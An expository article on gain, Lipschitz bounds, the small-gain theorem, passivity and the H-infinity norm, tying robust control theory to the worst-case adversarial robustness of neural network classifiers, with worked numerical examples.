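# Small-gain theorems, H-infinity norms and Lipschitz bounds: from robust control to neural network robustness

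## Signals, norms and gain

Robust control is the part of control engineering that deals with systems the engineer knows only roughly, such as an aircraft whose mass falls as it burns fuel. The usual approach is to design a controller that limits how strongly a disturbance can be amplified in the worst case, for every system that fits the rough description. In the early 2010s, machine learning researchers found a related problem: accurate image classifiers would misclassify an image after a change almost too small for a person to see. Researchers in both fields therefore ask how much a small disturbance can change the output in the worst case, and they use much of the same mathematics to answer this, though often under different names.

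The control side is older. *Input–Output Stability*, by Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, traces it to the electronic feedback amplifier that H.S. Black developed in 1927 and to the design methods that Nyquist and Bode built on it at Bell Telephone Laboratories. George Zames gave the theory its modern form while he was a doctoral student at MIT. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial essay by colleagues, his thesis used functional analysis to define the gain of a system, and he preferred to describe an uncertain system by what it does to its inputs. This is useful for an amplifier with many imperfect stages, because no one should trust a detailed model of its internals. The owner of a trained neural network knows every weight exactly, but there are far too many weights to reason about one by one, so a bound that relates input to output is useful there too.

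### Measuring vectors and signals

A norm measures the size of a vector, such as a disturbance to a signal. It assigns to each vector x a number ‖x‖ that is zero only for the zero vector, and it satisfies ‖cx‖ = |c|‖x‖ for every number c and ‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ for all vectors x and y. The Euclidean norm is the usual length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two can differ greatly for the same vector. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector with 784 entries, and changing every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.28 in the Euclidean norm.

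A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as a voltage or the angle of a rudder. It may have several components at once. The usual norm in robust control is the L2 norm,

‖u‖ = ( ∫ |u(t)|² dt )^(1/2), with the integral running from time 0 to infinity.

The square of the L2 norm is called the energy of the signal. For a voltage across a one-ohm resistor, it equals the energy the resistor dissipates. A signal that equals 3 for four seconds and zero afterwards has energy 36 and norm 6. A nonzero constant signal that lasts forever has infinite energy, so engineers often cut signals off at a time T, work with the finite norms, and look for bounds that hold for every T. For sampled signals, a sum replaces the integral in the norm.

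### Gain

A system, in this vocabulary, is a map that turns each input signal into an output signal. Its gain is the largest ratio of output size to input size:

γ(S) = sup ‖S(u)‖ / ‖u‖, over all inputs u of finite, non-zero norm.

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. Lecture slides from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm (2010), use this formula and define a system as stable when its gain is finite.

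The simplest case is a function without memory, whose output at each moment depends only on the input at that moment. Suppose that |f(x)| is at most K|x| for all x, with equality at some non-zero point x*. Squaring and integrating shows that the output norm is at most K times the input norm. The slides from LTH, the engineering faculty in Lund, give an input that reaches this bound by staying at x* for one second and then dropping to zero. The gain is therefore K.

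With several inputs and outputs, gain depends on direction as well. The lecture slides *Introduction to Multivariable Control* work through the matrix G with rows (5, 4) and (3, 2), feeding it five inputs that all have Euclidean length 1:

| Input | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 3) | 5.83 |
| (0, 1) | (4, 2) | 4.47 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | (6.36, 3.54) | 7.30 |
| (0.707, −0.707) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.00 |
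| (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 |

The largest and smallest values over all directions are the singular values of G. For a real matrix they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of GᵀG, here 7.343 and 0.272. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the gain of the matrix, and an input along (0.794, 0.608) attains it. Trying a few inputs is a poor way to find the gain, since the first two rows of the table would give an estimate below 6.

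The eigenvalues of G itself do not generally give its gain, because they measure amplification only for inputs whose direction G preserves. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 100) and (0, 0) has both eigenvalues equal to zero, yet it maps (0, 1) to (100, 0), a gain of 100.

### Gain and incremental gain

Gain compares an output with zero. Robustness concerns two outputs, one with the disturbance and one without it. For a linear system the distinction disappears, because S(u₁) − S(u₂) = S(u₁ − u₂), and a bound on single responses is automatically a bound on differences. For a nonlinear system a separate quantity is necessary, the incremental gain:

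sup ‖S(u₁) − S(u₂)‖ / ‖u₁ − u₂‖, over all pairs of different inputs.

Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre (2021), in *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis*, credit the idea to Zames and give a short "bilingual dictionary" that equates finite incremental gain in control engineering with the Lipschitz property in mathematics. For a function f without memory, the incremental gain is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(y)| is at most L|x − y| for every x and y. Some authors also use "Lipschitz" for systems with memory. For example, *React to Surprises* (2025), a paper on neural network controllers, uses "Lipschitz bound" and "incremental gain bound" as synonyms.

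The function f(x) = x sin(100x) has a gain of 1 but an infinite incremental gain, or Lipschitz constant. The gain is 1 because the sine never exceeds 1 in size, so the output is never larger in size than the input, and the two are equal at x = π/200. The incremental gain is infinite because the slope, sin(100x) + 100x cos(100x), is unbounded as x grows. For example, moving the input from π to π + 0.0157 changes the output from 0 to about 3.16, roughly 200 times the change in the input, and this ratio is larger further from zero.

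A constant offset can make the gain infinite while the Lipschitz constant stays finite. Take f(x) = 0.5x + 1. Its outputs are always half as far apart as its inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is 0.5. But the output at zero is 1, so the gain is infinite. The ratio of output to input is about 1,000 at x = 0.001 and grows without limit as x shrinks to zero. Neural networks almost always contain such offsets, known as biases, so a typical network has infinite gain and a finite Lipschitz constant. Classical stability theory excludes this case by assumption. Falb, Freedman and Zames, in *Input-Output Stability*, require a "bounded nonlinearity" N to satisfy N(0) = 0 as well as |N(h)| ≤ c|h|. If zero input gives zero output, choosing u₂ = 0 shows that the gain cannot exceed the incremental gain. *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems* (2016)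 can therefore infer a finite gain from a finite incremental gain, though the sine example shows that the reverse inference fails.

In the abstract of *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966), Zames announces conditions for the "boundedness and continuity" of feedback systems. He argues in the paper that continuity matters because a well-behaved system's outputs should not be critically sensitive to small changes in its inputs, such as those caused by noise.

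Researchers disagree somewhat about whether control always needs the stronger notion. Heath and Carrasco (2024), in *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, prove that ordinary gain is sometimes enough. If a system has gain h and its input is persistent noise plus a finite-energy signal, the long-run root-mean-square size of the output is at most h times that of the noise, because the finite-energy signal has zero average power over infinite time. Under further conditions, they extend the result to inputs that settle to a constant. This seems a fair correction to the view that finite gain alone gives no guarantee about noise, but it helps little with classifiers. A classifier receives a single image, so there is no long run to average over, and the undisturbed image is much larger than the disturbance. Robustness depends on the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), which a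 bound on f(x + δ) alone does not control.

### Networks and adversarial perturbations

A feedforward network is a chain of layers through which the data pass once. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to each entry. The most common activation in this literature is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer computes max(0, Wx + b). The bias cancels in the difference between two values of Wx + b, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W. If W is the 2-by-2 matrix above and b is zero, the constant equals this bound, 7.343, because inputs with positive entries give positive outputs, which ReLU does not change.

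The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The predicted class jumps when the input crosses a boundary between classes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that no classifier whose prediction ever changes can be Lipschitz in the strict sense, and that a statement about a classifier's Lipschitz constant refers to its scores.

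An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ that makes the classifier wrong. For an input x with correct label y, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines x + δ as an adversarial example at radius ε if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the predicted class at x + δ differs from y. A robustness requirement must therefore specify both the norm and the radius. The maximum norm permits a tiny change to every pixel, while the Euclidean norm limits the total change across all pixels. Neither norm matches human perception well, but each makes the requirement precise enough to prove or refute.

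The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They searched for the smallest perturbation δ that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated the solution with a numerical optimiser. For a small network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, distortions with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) were enough to make it misclassify every training image. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, caused an error rate of 5%.

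A short calculation explains most of this gap. Near a given image, the difference between two class scores changes by roughly g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, where δᵢ is the change in pixel i and gᵢ is the difference's sensitivity to that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst perturbation changes each one by the full ε, in the direction that gives every term the same sign. With 784 pixels of sensitivity 1 and ε = 0.01, the total is 7.84. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical total is about 0.28, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28.

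*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a general version for Euclidean distance. In d dimensions, a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the label. This holds for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones if the boundary between classes curves little enough. The paper's experiments with deep networks support the result. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had calculated a factor of at least 15 for one linear classifier in 2,500 dimensions. The 2016 paper also covers an adversary who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions. The perturbation then needs to be only about ten times as long as the minimum, which may still be hard to see.

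Testing with random noise, however extensive, gives little information about the worst case. An adversarial perturbation corresponds to the worst-case disturbance in control theory. Such perturbations are usually described as attacks, but Brau and colleagues remark that the mathematics does not depend on anyone intending harm. If nobody is searching for bad inputs, the results of random tests may be the relevant ones, depending on the application. A worst-case bound holds whether or not anyone is searching.

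### Cascades and loops

Components can be joined in a cascade or in a feedback loop. In a cascade, the output of component 1 is the input to component 2, and no signal returns to component 1. In a feedback loop, each component receives the other's output plus an external disturbance, d₁ or d₂, so component 1 receives d₁ + y₂ and produces y₁, while component 2 receives d₂ + y₁ and produces y₂. A network that labels photographs is a cascade of layers. If the same network steers a car, it is also part of a feedback loop, because its output moves the car and so changes the next image.

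The gain of a cascade is at most the product of its components' gains. The same holds for incremental gains, which gives the product bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. In a loop, a signal can build up even when both gains are below one. Suppose both components multiply their input by 0.9. In cascade they shrink a signal to 0.81 of its size, but in a loop with d₂ = 0, the equations give y₁ = 0.9d₁ + 0.81y₁, so y₁ is about 4.7 times d₁. The small-gain theorem guarantees that this build-up stays bounded if the product of the two gains is less than one.

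A feedback loop may have no solution. If both components are identity maps, which pass their input on unchanged, then y₁ = d₁ + y₂ and y₂ = d₂ + y₁. Adding these equations gives d₁ + d₂ = 0, and Teel and colleagues observe that no outputs exist for disturbances that violate this condition. A loop is well-posed if its equations have exactly one causal solution for every external input. In a causal solution, the present never depends on the future. A cascade of well-defined components doesn't need to be checked for well-posedness.

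A feedback loop can have infinite incremental gain even when each of its components has finite incremental gain. Heath and Carrasco simulated a loop containing a stable linear filter and a saturation, which clips values to the range from −1 to 1. The saturation has Lipschitz constant 1, and the filter's incremental gain is finite. They applied a step of height 2.7 and then the same step one sample later, so the two inputs differed at only one sample. With the filter's strength set to 0.6, the difference between the two outputs had finite energy. With the strength set to 1, the loop's gain was still finite, at most 31.332, but both outputs oscillated indefinitely and out of step. The energy of their difference therefore grows without limit, and the loop's incremental gain is infinite.

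## The small-gain theorem

If each trip round a feedback loop multiplies a signal's size by a factor below one, the contributions of successive trips have a finite sum. The small-gain theorem uses this idea to guarantee that a loop is stable, even when its components are nonlinear, time-varying or only partly known.

### Statement and proof

Take the loop of the previous section, and write u₁ = d₁ + y₂ and u₂ = d₂ + y₁ for the inputs to its two components. Let their gains be γ₁ and γ₂, and assume that the loop is well-posed. If γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop has finite gain, and

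‖u₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖) / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

The proof uses truncated signals, with ‖u‖_T for the norm of u cut off at time T. A causal component with gain γ satisfies ‖y‖_T ≤ γ‖u‖_T for every T, because its output up to time T does not depend on later inputs. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, define gain in this truncated form. The triangle inequality and the two gains then give

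‖u₁‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + ‖y₂‖_T
≤ ‖d₁‖_T + γ₂‖u₂‖_T
≤ ‖d₁‖_T + γ₂‖d₂‖_T + γ₁γ₂‖u₁‖_T.

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ₁γ₂, which is positive, gives the bound up to time T. Since the bound holds for every T, it also holds for the whole signal. The truncation is necessary because we can subtract γ₁γ₂‖u₁‖ from both sides only if it is finite, and the theorem has to prove that it is finite for the whole signal.

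With gains of 2 and 0.4 and no disturbance d₂, u₁ is at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as large as d₁. Two components that multiply by 2 and 0.4 reach this limit. If d₁ = 1, then u₁ = 5, y₁ = 10 and y₂ = 4, which satisfies u₁ = d₁ + y₂. If component 2 multiplies by −0.4 instead, u₁ is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, but the theorem still gives a bound of 5 because the gains are the same.

Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara, in *Causality of General Input-Output Systems and Extended Small-Gain Theorem*, point out that Zames did not assume causality and defined gain through truncated signals, while later textbook versions assume causality and use whole signals. For example, a hypothetical device that outputs its input one second early has a gain of 1 on whole signals but infinite gain on truncated ones, because the output begins before the input does. The two definitions agree for causal components with exactly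 one output per input. Nagira and colleagues also allow components with several possible outputs for an input, or none. For these, Zames's definition can give an arbitrarily larger gain, which makes the small-gain condition harder to meet.

### Why the loop must be well-posed

The inequality limits the size of any solution but does not guarantee that one exists. *On the Nyquist Criterion and the Scaled Relative Graph for SISO systems* (2025) notes that a bound on ordinary gain allows no conclusion about well-posedness or causality. Two examples show what can go wrong. In both, component 2 is the identity, d₂ is zero and component 1 is a function f with gain 0.8, so the loop equation is u = d₁ + f(u).

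First let f(x) be 0.8x for x up to 1 and −0.8x for larger x. Then u − f(u) is at most 0.2 when u ≤ 1 and more than 1.8 when u > 1, so the equation has no solution for d₁ = 1. Now let f(x) = 0.8x sin(100x). For d₁ = 1 the equation has more than a hundred solutions, spread between 0.56 and 5. All of them satisfy the theorem's bound of 5, but the equations don't determine which one the loop will produce.

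A physical loop always does something, so a failure of this kind points to a defect in the model. *The Legacy of George Zames* describes a paper, developed from his thesis, in which he asked for a model "that does not lead to impossible results in feedback problems". He found that a generalised form of delay or attenuation was central to the answer. Even a model with exactly one solution can mislead. If both components multiply by 2, the equation u = d₁ + 4u has the harmless-looking solution u = −d₁/3. But if the loop contains a one-second delay, even if that is short compared with every other timescale of interest, a constant d₁ = 1 makes u take the values 1, 5, 21, 85 and so on.

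### Separated graphs

Teel and colleagues derive the theorem from a more general geometric fact. The graph of component 1 is the set of all its (input, output) pairs. The inverse graph of component 2 is the set of all its (output, input) pairs, so both sets lie in the same space. If signals were single numbers, this space would be a plane. With gains of 2 and 0.4, the graph of component 1 would lie in a double cone around the horizontal axis, where slopes are at most 2 in size. The inverse graph of component 2 would lie in a double cone around the vertical axis, where slopes are at least 1/0.4 = 2.5 in size. The cones meet only at the origin.

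The disturbance is the displacement between a point of one graph and a point of the other, since (u₁, y₁) − (y₂, u₂) = (d₁, −d₂). If the graphs come close together far from the origin, a small disturbance can sustain large signals. In the example, the lines of slope 2 and 2.5 reach the height 2u at horizontal positions u and 0.8u. These positions are 0.2u apart, so setting 0.2u = d₁ gives u = 5d₁, as before. By the graph separation theorem of Teel and colleagues, a well-posed loop is stable if and only if the size of each signal in the inverse graph is bounded by a function of its distance from the graph of component 1. The graph of this function can be a curve, and finite gain is the special case in which it is a straight line.

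The cones can also have curved edges. Teel and colleagues analyze a loop in which component 1 saturates, with output at most c·min(|u|, 1), and component 2 has output at most ε(exp|u| − 1), both measured by the largest value over time. Component 2 has infinite gain, because an exponential eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its input. The loop is still stable if ε < 1/(exp(c) − 1), which is about 0.58 for c = 1. The small-gain condition in such cases is that applying one gain function after the other shrinks every positive number, with a margin. *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) extends the result to systems that do not start at rest by adding a term for the initial state to the bound.

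Separation also explains why a stable loop tolerates some error in the model of a component. Suppose every signal x in the true component's graph lies within a distance δ‖x‖ of the model's graph, and let β be the gain from the disturbances to (u₁, y₁) in the modelled loop. Then the true loop has finite gain if δβ < 1. The smallest such δ is the directed gap between the two systems, which remains useful for unstable components, whose gain is infinite. Zames and his student El-Sakkary introduced this way of measuring model error in 1980.

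### The incremental version

Zames also proved that if the product of the *incremental* gains is below one, the loop has finite incremental gain. The proof applies the same inequalities to the difference between two solutions. With incremental gains of 2 and 0.4, changing d₁ changes u₁ by at most five times as much.

This stronger assumption makes it unnecessary to assume well-posedness separately. For fixed disturbances d₁ and d₂, the map F(u) = d₁ + Σ₂(d₂ + Σ₁(u)) sends a candidate signal u once round the loop and adds the disturbances, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two components. A solution of the loop is a signal with F(u) = u. Each trip round the loop multiplies the distance between any two candidates by at most 0.8. By Banach's contraction mapping theorem, such a map on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.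 For components that multiply by 2 and 0.4, with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, starting from zero gives 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and so on, converging to 5.

*Analysis of Non-Square Nonlinear MIMO Systems using Scaled Relative Graphs* (2025) proves the incremental theorem this way for general complete normed spaces. Applying the fixed-point argument on each interval from 0 to T shows that the solution is also causal. According to the memorial essay, Zames got the idea of using contraction mappings from a graduate course Isadore Singer taught at MIT. The same argument also applies to equilibrium networks, neural networks whose output is defined through the solution of an equation.

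The function 0.8x sin(100x) fails the incremental condition because its slope is unbounded. The theorem implies that the incremental gains in Heath and Carrasco's filter-and-saturation loop had a product of at least one.

### What gain leaves out: sign and phase

The system with transfer function 1/(s+1) has input u and output x, related by x′ = −x + u. A constant input c makes the output settle at c, and no input is amplified more, so the gain is 1. Negative feedback of strength k sets u = d − kx, where d is a disturbance, so the loop obeys x′ = −(1 + k)x + d. The loop is stable for every positive k, and its gain from d to x is 1/(1 + k), so stronger feedback suppresses the disturbance better.

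The small-gain theorem covers only k below 1. At k = 0.9 it bounds the gain from d to x by 10, but the true gain is 0.53. At k = 100 it does not apply, although the true gain is below 0.01. The theorem uses only the gain of the feedback, which is the same for strengths −k and +k. With positive feedback the loop obeys x′ = (k − 1)x + d, which is unstable from k = 1 onwards, so the limit of 1 cannot be raised without knowing the sign of the feedback.

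An engineer who knows the sign of k can use it before applying the theorem. Suppose k lies between 0 and 10. It can be treated as a known feedback of 5 plus an unknown remainder of at most 5 in size. The known part turns 1/(s+1) into 1/(s+6), which has gain 1/6, so the product of the gains is at most 5/6, which is below 1. The same method works for any upper limit on k, even if the feedback is nonlinear or varies with time, provided its ratio of output to input stays in the range. Teel and colleagues also apply it to an unstable system, 175/((s−1)(s+4)²), and show that negative feedback stabilises it whenever the feedback strength stays between 0.214 and 0.372.

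Passivity is the main alternative to small gain, and it constrains sign rather than size. A system is passive if the integral of input times output from 0 to T is never negative. If the input is a voltage and the output a current, this integral is the energy that the system absorbs. For x′ = −x + u with x(0) = 0, the integral of ux equals ½x(T)² plus the integral of x², so the system is passive. Multiplication by a positive k is also passive. In one version of the passivity theorem, a negative feedback loop has finite gain if, for each component, the integral of input times output is at least some positive multiple of the integral of the output squared. The multiple is 1 for the first system and 1/k for the second, so the theorem covers their feedback loop for every positive k.

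*A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) points out that many stable loops satisfy neither condition. One example is two copies of 1/(s+1) in series, with negative feedback of 1.5. The product of the gains is 1.5, which violates the small-gain condition. For sinusoids faster than one radian per second, the output of the two filters lags the input by more than a quarter of a cycle, which violates passivity. But at those frequencies the filters have a combined gain below 0.5, so the product with the feedback gain is below 0.75. The theorem applies to nonlinear systems with the same pattern, which violate incremental passivity only where their incremental gain is small. It guarantees finite incremental gain, whereas earlier combinations of the two conditions guaranteed only that signals stay bounded.

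Chaffey and colleagues derive both classical conditions, small gain and passivity, from the scaled relative graph, which has a point in the complex plane for each pair of inputs. The point's distance from the origin is the size of the output difference divided by the size of the input difference, and its angle is the angle between the two differences. Small gain confines the graph to a disc, and passivity confines it to a half-plane. *Loop Shaping with Scaled Relative Graphs* (2022) defines a robustness margin as the shortest distance between the graph of one component's inverse and the negative of the other component's graph. The reciprocal of this margin bounds the incremental gain of the loop. With incremental gains of 2 and 0.4 and no information about angles, the distance is at least 1/2 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the bound from d₁ to y₁ is 10, the same as the small-gain value of 2 × 5. Knowing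 the angles can only raise the lower bound on the distance.

### When the condition is necessary

The small-gain condition looks conservative in these examples because it does not use all the information they contain. If we know only a gain bound for component 2, the condition usually cannot be relaxed.

A mass on a lightly damped spring shows why. Its position x obeys x″ + 0.2x′ + x = u, where u is an applied force. The gain from u to x is about 5.03, and long sinusoidal forces near the natural frequency come close to reaching it. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for any feedback with gain below 0.199. Suppose the feedback is a restoring force of 0.2x that arrives a quarter of a cycle late. When x = cos t, this force is −0.2 sin t, which is 0.2 times the velocity, so it cancels the damping and the oscillation never dies out. The product of the gains is 1.005, just above the theorem's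 limit of 1.

The general way to destabilise a loop containing a linear, time-invariant system is to find the frequency that the system amplifies most, then choose a feedback that multiplies by the reciprocal of that gain and delays the signal until it returns in phase. Cyrus and Lessard (2021), in *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems*, note that a constant multiplier with a delay is enough. Logemann (1991), in *Circle Criteria, Small-gain Conditions and Internal Stability for Infinite-dimensional Systems*, proved that the small-gain limit is sharp for a large class that includes systems with delays and systems spread out in space. When the product of the gains is exactly one, some linear system with real coefficients and finitely many states destabilises the loop, and if complex coefficients are allowed, a constant is enough.

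Khong and van der Schaft prove that a single finite bound on the loop's gain holds for every unknown component, linear or nonlinear, with gain at most α if and only if the known component's gain is below 1/α. The known component is a linear time-invariant system, possibly with an invertible linear map of gain 1 before and after it, and these maps may vary with time. When the gain condition fails, each loop may still have finite gain, but no single bound holds for all of them.

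Their proof of necessity turns on a result called the S-procedure lossless theorem. Here it implies that if the loop bound follows from the gain bound alone, then some fixed weight μ ≥ 0 combines the two into one inequality that holds for all signals. With the disturbances set to zero, and G standing for the known time-invariant part, the combined inequality reads

‖u‖² + ‖Gu‖² + μ(α²‖Gu‖² − ‖u‖²) ≤ 0.

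The first two terms are positive for any non-zero u, so the bracket must be negative. That means α‖Gu‖ < ‖u‖, and because μ is the same for every u, the gain of G is strictly below 1/α.

The following table gives the status of the condition under different assumptions. All rows follow the survey by Cyrus and Lessard except the third, which follows Khong and van der Schaft's own statement.

| Known component | Unknown component, with bounded gain | Status of the small-gain condition |
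|---|---|---|
| Linear, time-invariant | Linear, time-invariant | Necessary and sufficient |
| Linear, time-invariant | Nonlinear, with memory | Necessary and sufficient |
| Linear, time-varying, of the form above | Nonlinear, with memory | Necessary and sufficient |
| Nonlinear, with fading memory | Nonlinear, with fading memory | Necessary and sufficient, for a modified gain |
| Linear, time-invariant | Memoryless, possibly time-varying | Sufficient only |

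The fourth row comes from *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* (Shamma, 1991). Fading memory means the influence of past inputs dies away. The result uses an "asymptotic gain" in place of the ordinary gain. The paper also proves necessity for linear time-varying systems with linear time-varying unknowns.

The last row matters in practice because many real nonlinearities, such as the saturation of a motor, have no memory and so cannot delay a signal. For the mass on a spring, a constant feedback force kx causes instability only when k is at least 1, five times the small-gain limit. Cyrus and Lessard explain the difference by splitting the proof into two steps. They first show that, for any known component, linear or not, if the graphs are not separated, some signals satisfy the gain bound and are arbitrarily large compared with the disturbances.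 They then look for an admissible unknown component that produces those signals, but a class restricted to memoryless functions may not contain one. Even for wider classes, the component they construct need not be causal, which is why necessity proofs usually add assumptions such as linearity and time-invariance.

Khong and van der Schaft also prove a converse for passivity. For a class of linear systems, a controlled robot is guaranteed to be stable with every passive environment only if the robot satisfies a strict form of passivity. The right condition therefore depends on what is known about the unknown part. If that part consists of several separate unknowns, a single gain bound on the whole is again too cautious, and the standard refinement is the structured singular value.

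### From nonlinear theory to robust control

The theorem began as a tool for nonlinear systems. Irwin Sandberg of Bell Telephone Laboratories published closely related conditions in July 1964. In *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), he wrote that Lyapunov's methods had not produced a definitive theory for even the simplest non-trivial nonlinear, time-varying feedback systems. He thought Nyquist's test for linear loops was so useful because it was an explicit condition on the frequency response. Zames's two-part paper of 1966 gave the theory in general form and also included the passivity theorem.

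For about a decade this work had little effect on the design of linear controllers. Safonov and Fan recall in their 1997 *Editorial* that in 1975 the small-gain theorem was still "an exotic plaything for nonlinear system theorists". Safonov helped change this, so the account is partly a participant's. Academic control theorists had concentrated on controllers that are optimal for an accurate model, and the first attempts to use them on realistic problems went badly. In one simulation, such a controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas.

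The change began at the MIT laboratory led by Michael Athans, who had consulted on the submarine study. In a 1975 master's thesis, his student P.K. Wong asked how far several gains in a control system could change at once before the system became unstable. In 1976 Safonov and Athans applied the methods of Zames and Sandberg to this question, although most people had regarded those methods as purely nonlinear theory. They proved that a standard optimal controller with access to the full state tolerates phase shifts of up to 60 degrees in all its input channels at once. Doyle showed in 1978 that this guarantee can vanish when the controller has to estimate the state. In related work, Safonov and Athans let the engineer specify, at each frequency, a set of modelling errors that the loop must tolerate, including nonlinearities as well as changes of gain and phase.

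Safonov's 1977 doctoral thesis put the problem in what became its standard form, which collects everything uncertain about a system into one block, connected in feedback with a fully known nominal system. The small-gain theorem then applies directly, with the modelling error as component 2. In 1978, a team of consultants at Honeywell began to plot singular values against frequency to show how much error a design could tolerate. Doyle, a member of the team, proved the results again in 1979 for linear systems only, using a version of Nyquist's test, because many engineers found the nonlinear theory intimidating.

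In 1982 Doyle, Wall and Stein observed that the theorem can also certify performance. A designer who wants the gain from a disturbance w to an error z to be below 0.1 can imagine a fictitious component that feeds z back into w with a gain of up to 10. By the theorem and its converse, a stable linear design remains stable with every such component exactly when the design's gain from w to z is below 0.1. The designer can therefore add the fictitious component to the real uncertainties and check stability and performance with a single test.

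## The H-infinity norm

To use the small-gain theorem in robust control, an engineer needs the gain of the known, linear part of the loop. For a stable linear system, this gain is the peak of the frequency response, called the H-infinity norm. A computer can find the norm to any desired accuracy, and a designer can search for the controller that minimizes it.

### Frequency response and energy gain

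When a sinusoidal input acts on a stable, linear, time-invariant system, the output settles into a sinusoid of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and a shift in time. The transfer function G(s) describes both changes. To obtain it from a differential equation, replace each derivative with a multiplication by s. For the mass on a spring in the previous section, with y for its position and u for the applied force, y″ + 0.2y′ + y = u becomes (s² + 0.2s + 1)y = u, so

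G(s) = 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1).

The frequency response is G(jω), where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second. The absolute value |G(jω)| is the ratio of output amplitude to input amplitude, and the angle of G(jω) is the phase shift. With several inputs and outputs, G(jω) is a matrix, and its largest singular value σ_max is the greatest amplification at that frequency over all combinations of inputs. The H-infinity norm is the peak over all frequencies:

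‖G‖∞ = sup σ_max(G(jω)), over all real ω.

The name H∞ comes from a space the mathematician Hardy introduced, which contains the functions that are analytic and bounded in the right half of the complex plane. In *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, Kwakernaak (1993) considers the name somewhat unfortunate for a design method.

Parseval's theorem shows that the peak equals the gain. It expresses the energy of a signal as an integral over frequency, ‖u‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |û(jω)|² dω, where û is the Fourier transform of u. Since ŷ = Gû, a system with one input and one output satisfies

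‖y‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² |û(jω)|² dω ≤ ‖G‖∞² ‖u‖².

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, complete the argument by choosing an input whose energy lies in a narrow band around the peak frequency. As the band narrows, the ratio ‖y‖/‖u‖ approaches ‖G‖∞, so no smaller bound holds for every input. Because the system is linear, the norm is also its incremental gain.

For the mass on a spring, |G(jω)|² = 1/((1 − ω²)² + 0.04ω²). It peaks at ω² = 0.98, or ω ≈ 0.99, where the gain is 1/√0.0396 ≈ 5.03. The reciprocal of this gain is the small-gain limit of 0.199 from the previous section.

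Other ways of measuring the input and output lead to other numbers. The best-known alternative is the H2 norm, which replaces the peak with an integral:

‖G‖₂ = ( (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω )^(1/2).

The following table applies formulas from Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum to the mass on a spring.

| Quantity | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at zero frequency | 1 | Final displacement under a constant force of 1 |
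| H2 norm | 1.58 | L2 norm of the response to a unit impulse; also the largest displacement that a force of energy 1 can cause |
| H-infinity norm | 5.03 | Largest ratio of the output's L2 norm to the input's |
| Integral of the absolute impulse response | 6.39 | Largest displacement that a force never exceeding 1 can cause |

The last value is larger than 5.03 because a force that switches between −1 and 1 in step with the oscillation produces a larger response than a sinusoid of the same amplitude.

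The H2 norm also gives the root-mean-square displacement under white noise, a random force with equal power at all frequencies. That makes it the natural measure of average performance, but it can't replace gain in the small-gain theorem, because the H2 norm of a cascade can exceed the product of its components' H2 norms. For example, the filter 1/(10s + 1) has an H2 norm of 0.224. Two of these filters in series have an H2 norm of 0.158, about three times the product of their individual norms, 0.05.

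### Computing the norm

One way to estimate the peak is to evaluate the frequency response at many frequencies and take the largest value. This gives only a lower bound, since a sharp resonance may fall between two of these frequencies. For the mass on a spring, evaluating at 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 would give an estimate of 1.32.

The standard methods avoid the grid. They start from a state-space description,

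x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx,

where the vector x is the system's state (for the mass, its position and velocity) and A is a matrix whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts. For a guess γ, form the Hamiltonian matrix H with block rows (A, γ⁻²BBᵀ) and (−CᵀC, −Aᵀ). The norm is below γ if and only if H has no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis. The reason is that jω is an eigenvalue of H exactly when some singular value of G(jω) equals γ. The response falls to zero at high frequencies, so if it never equals γ, it stays below γ everywhere.

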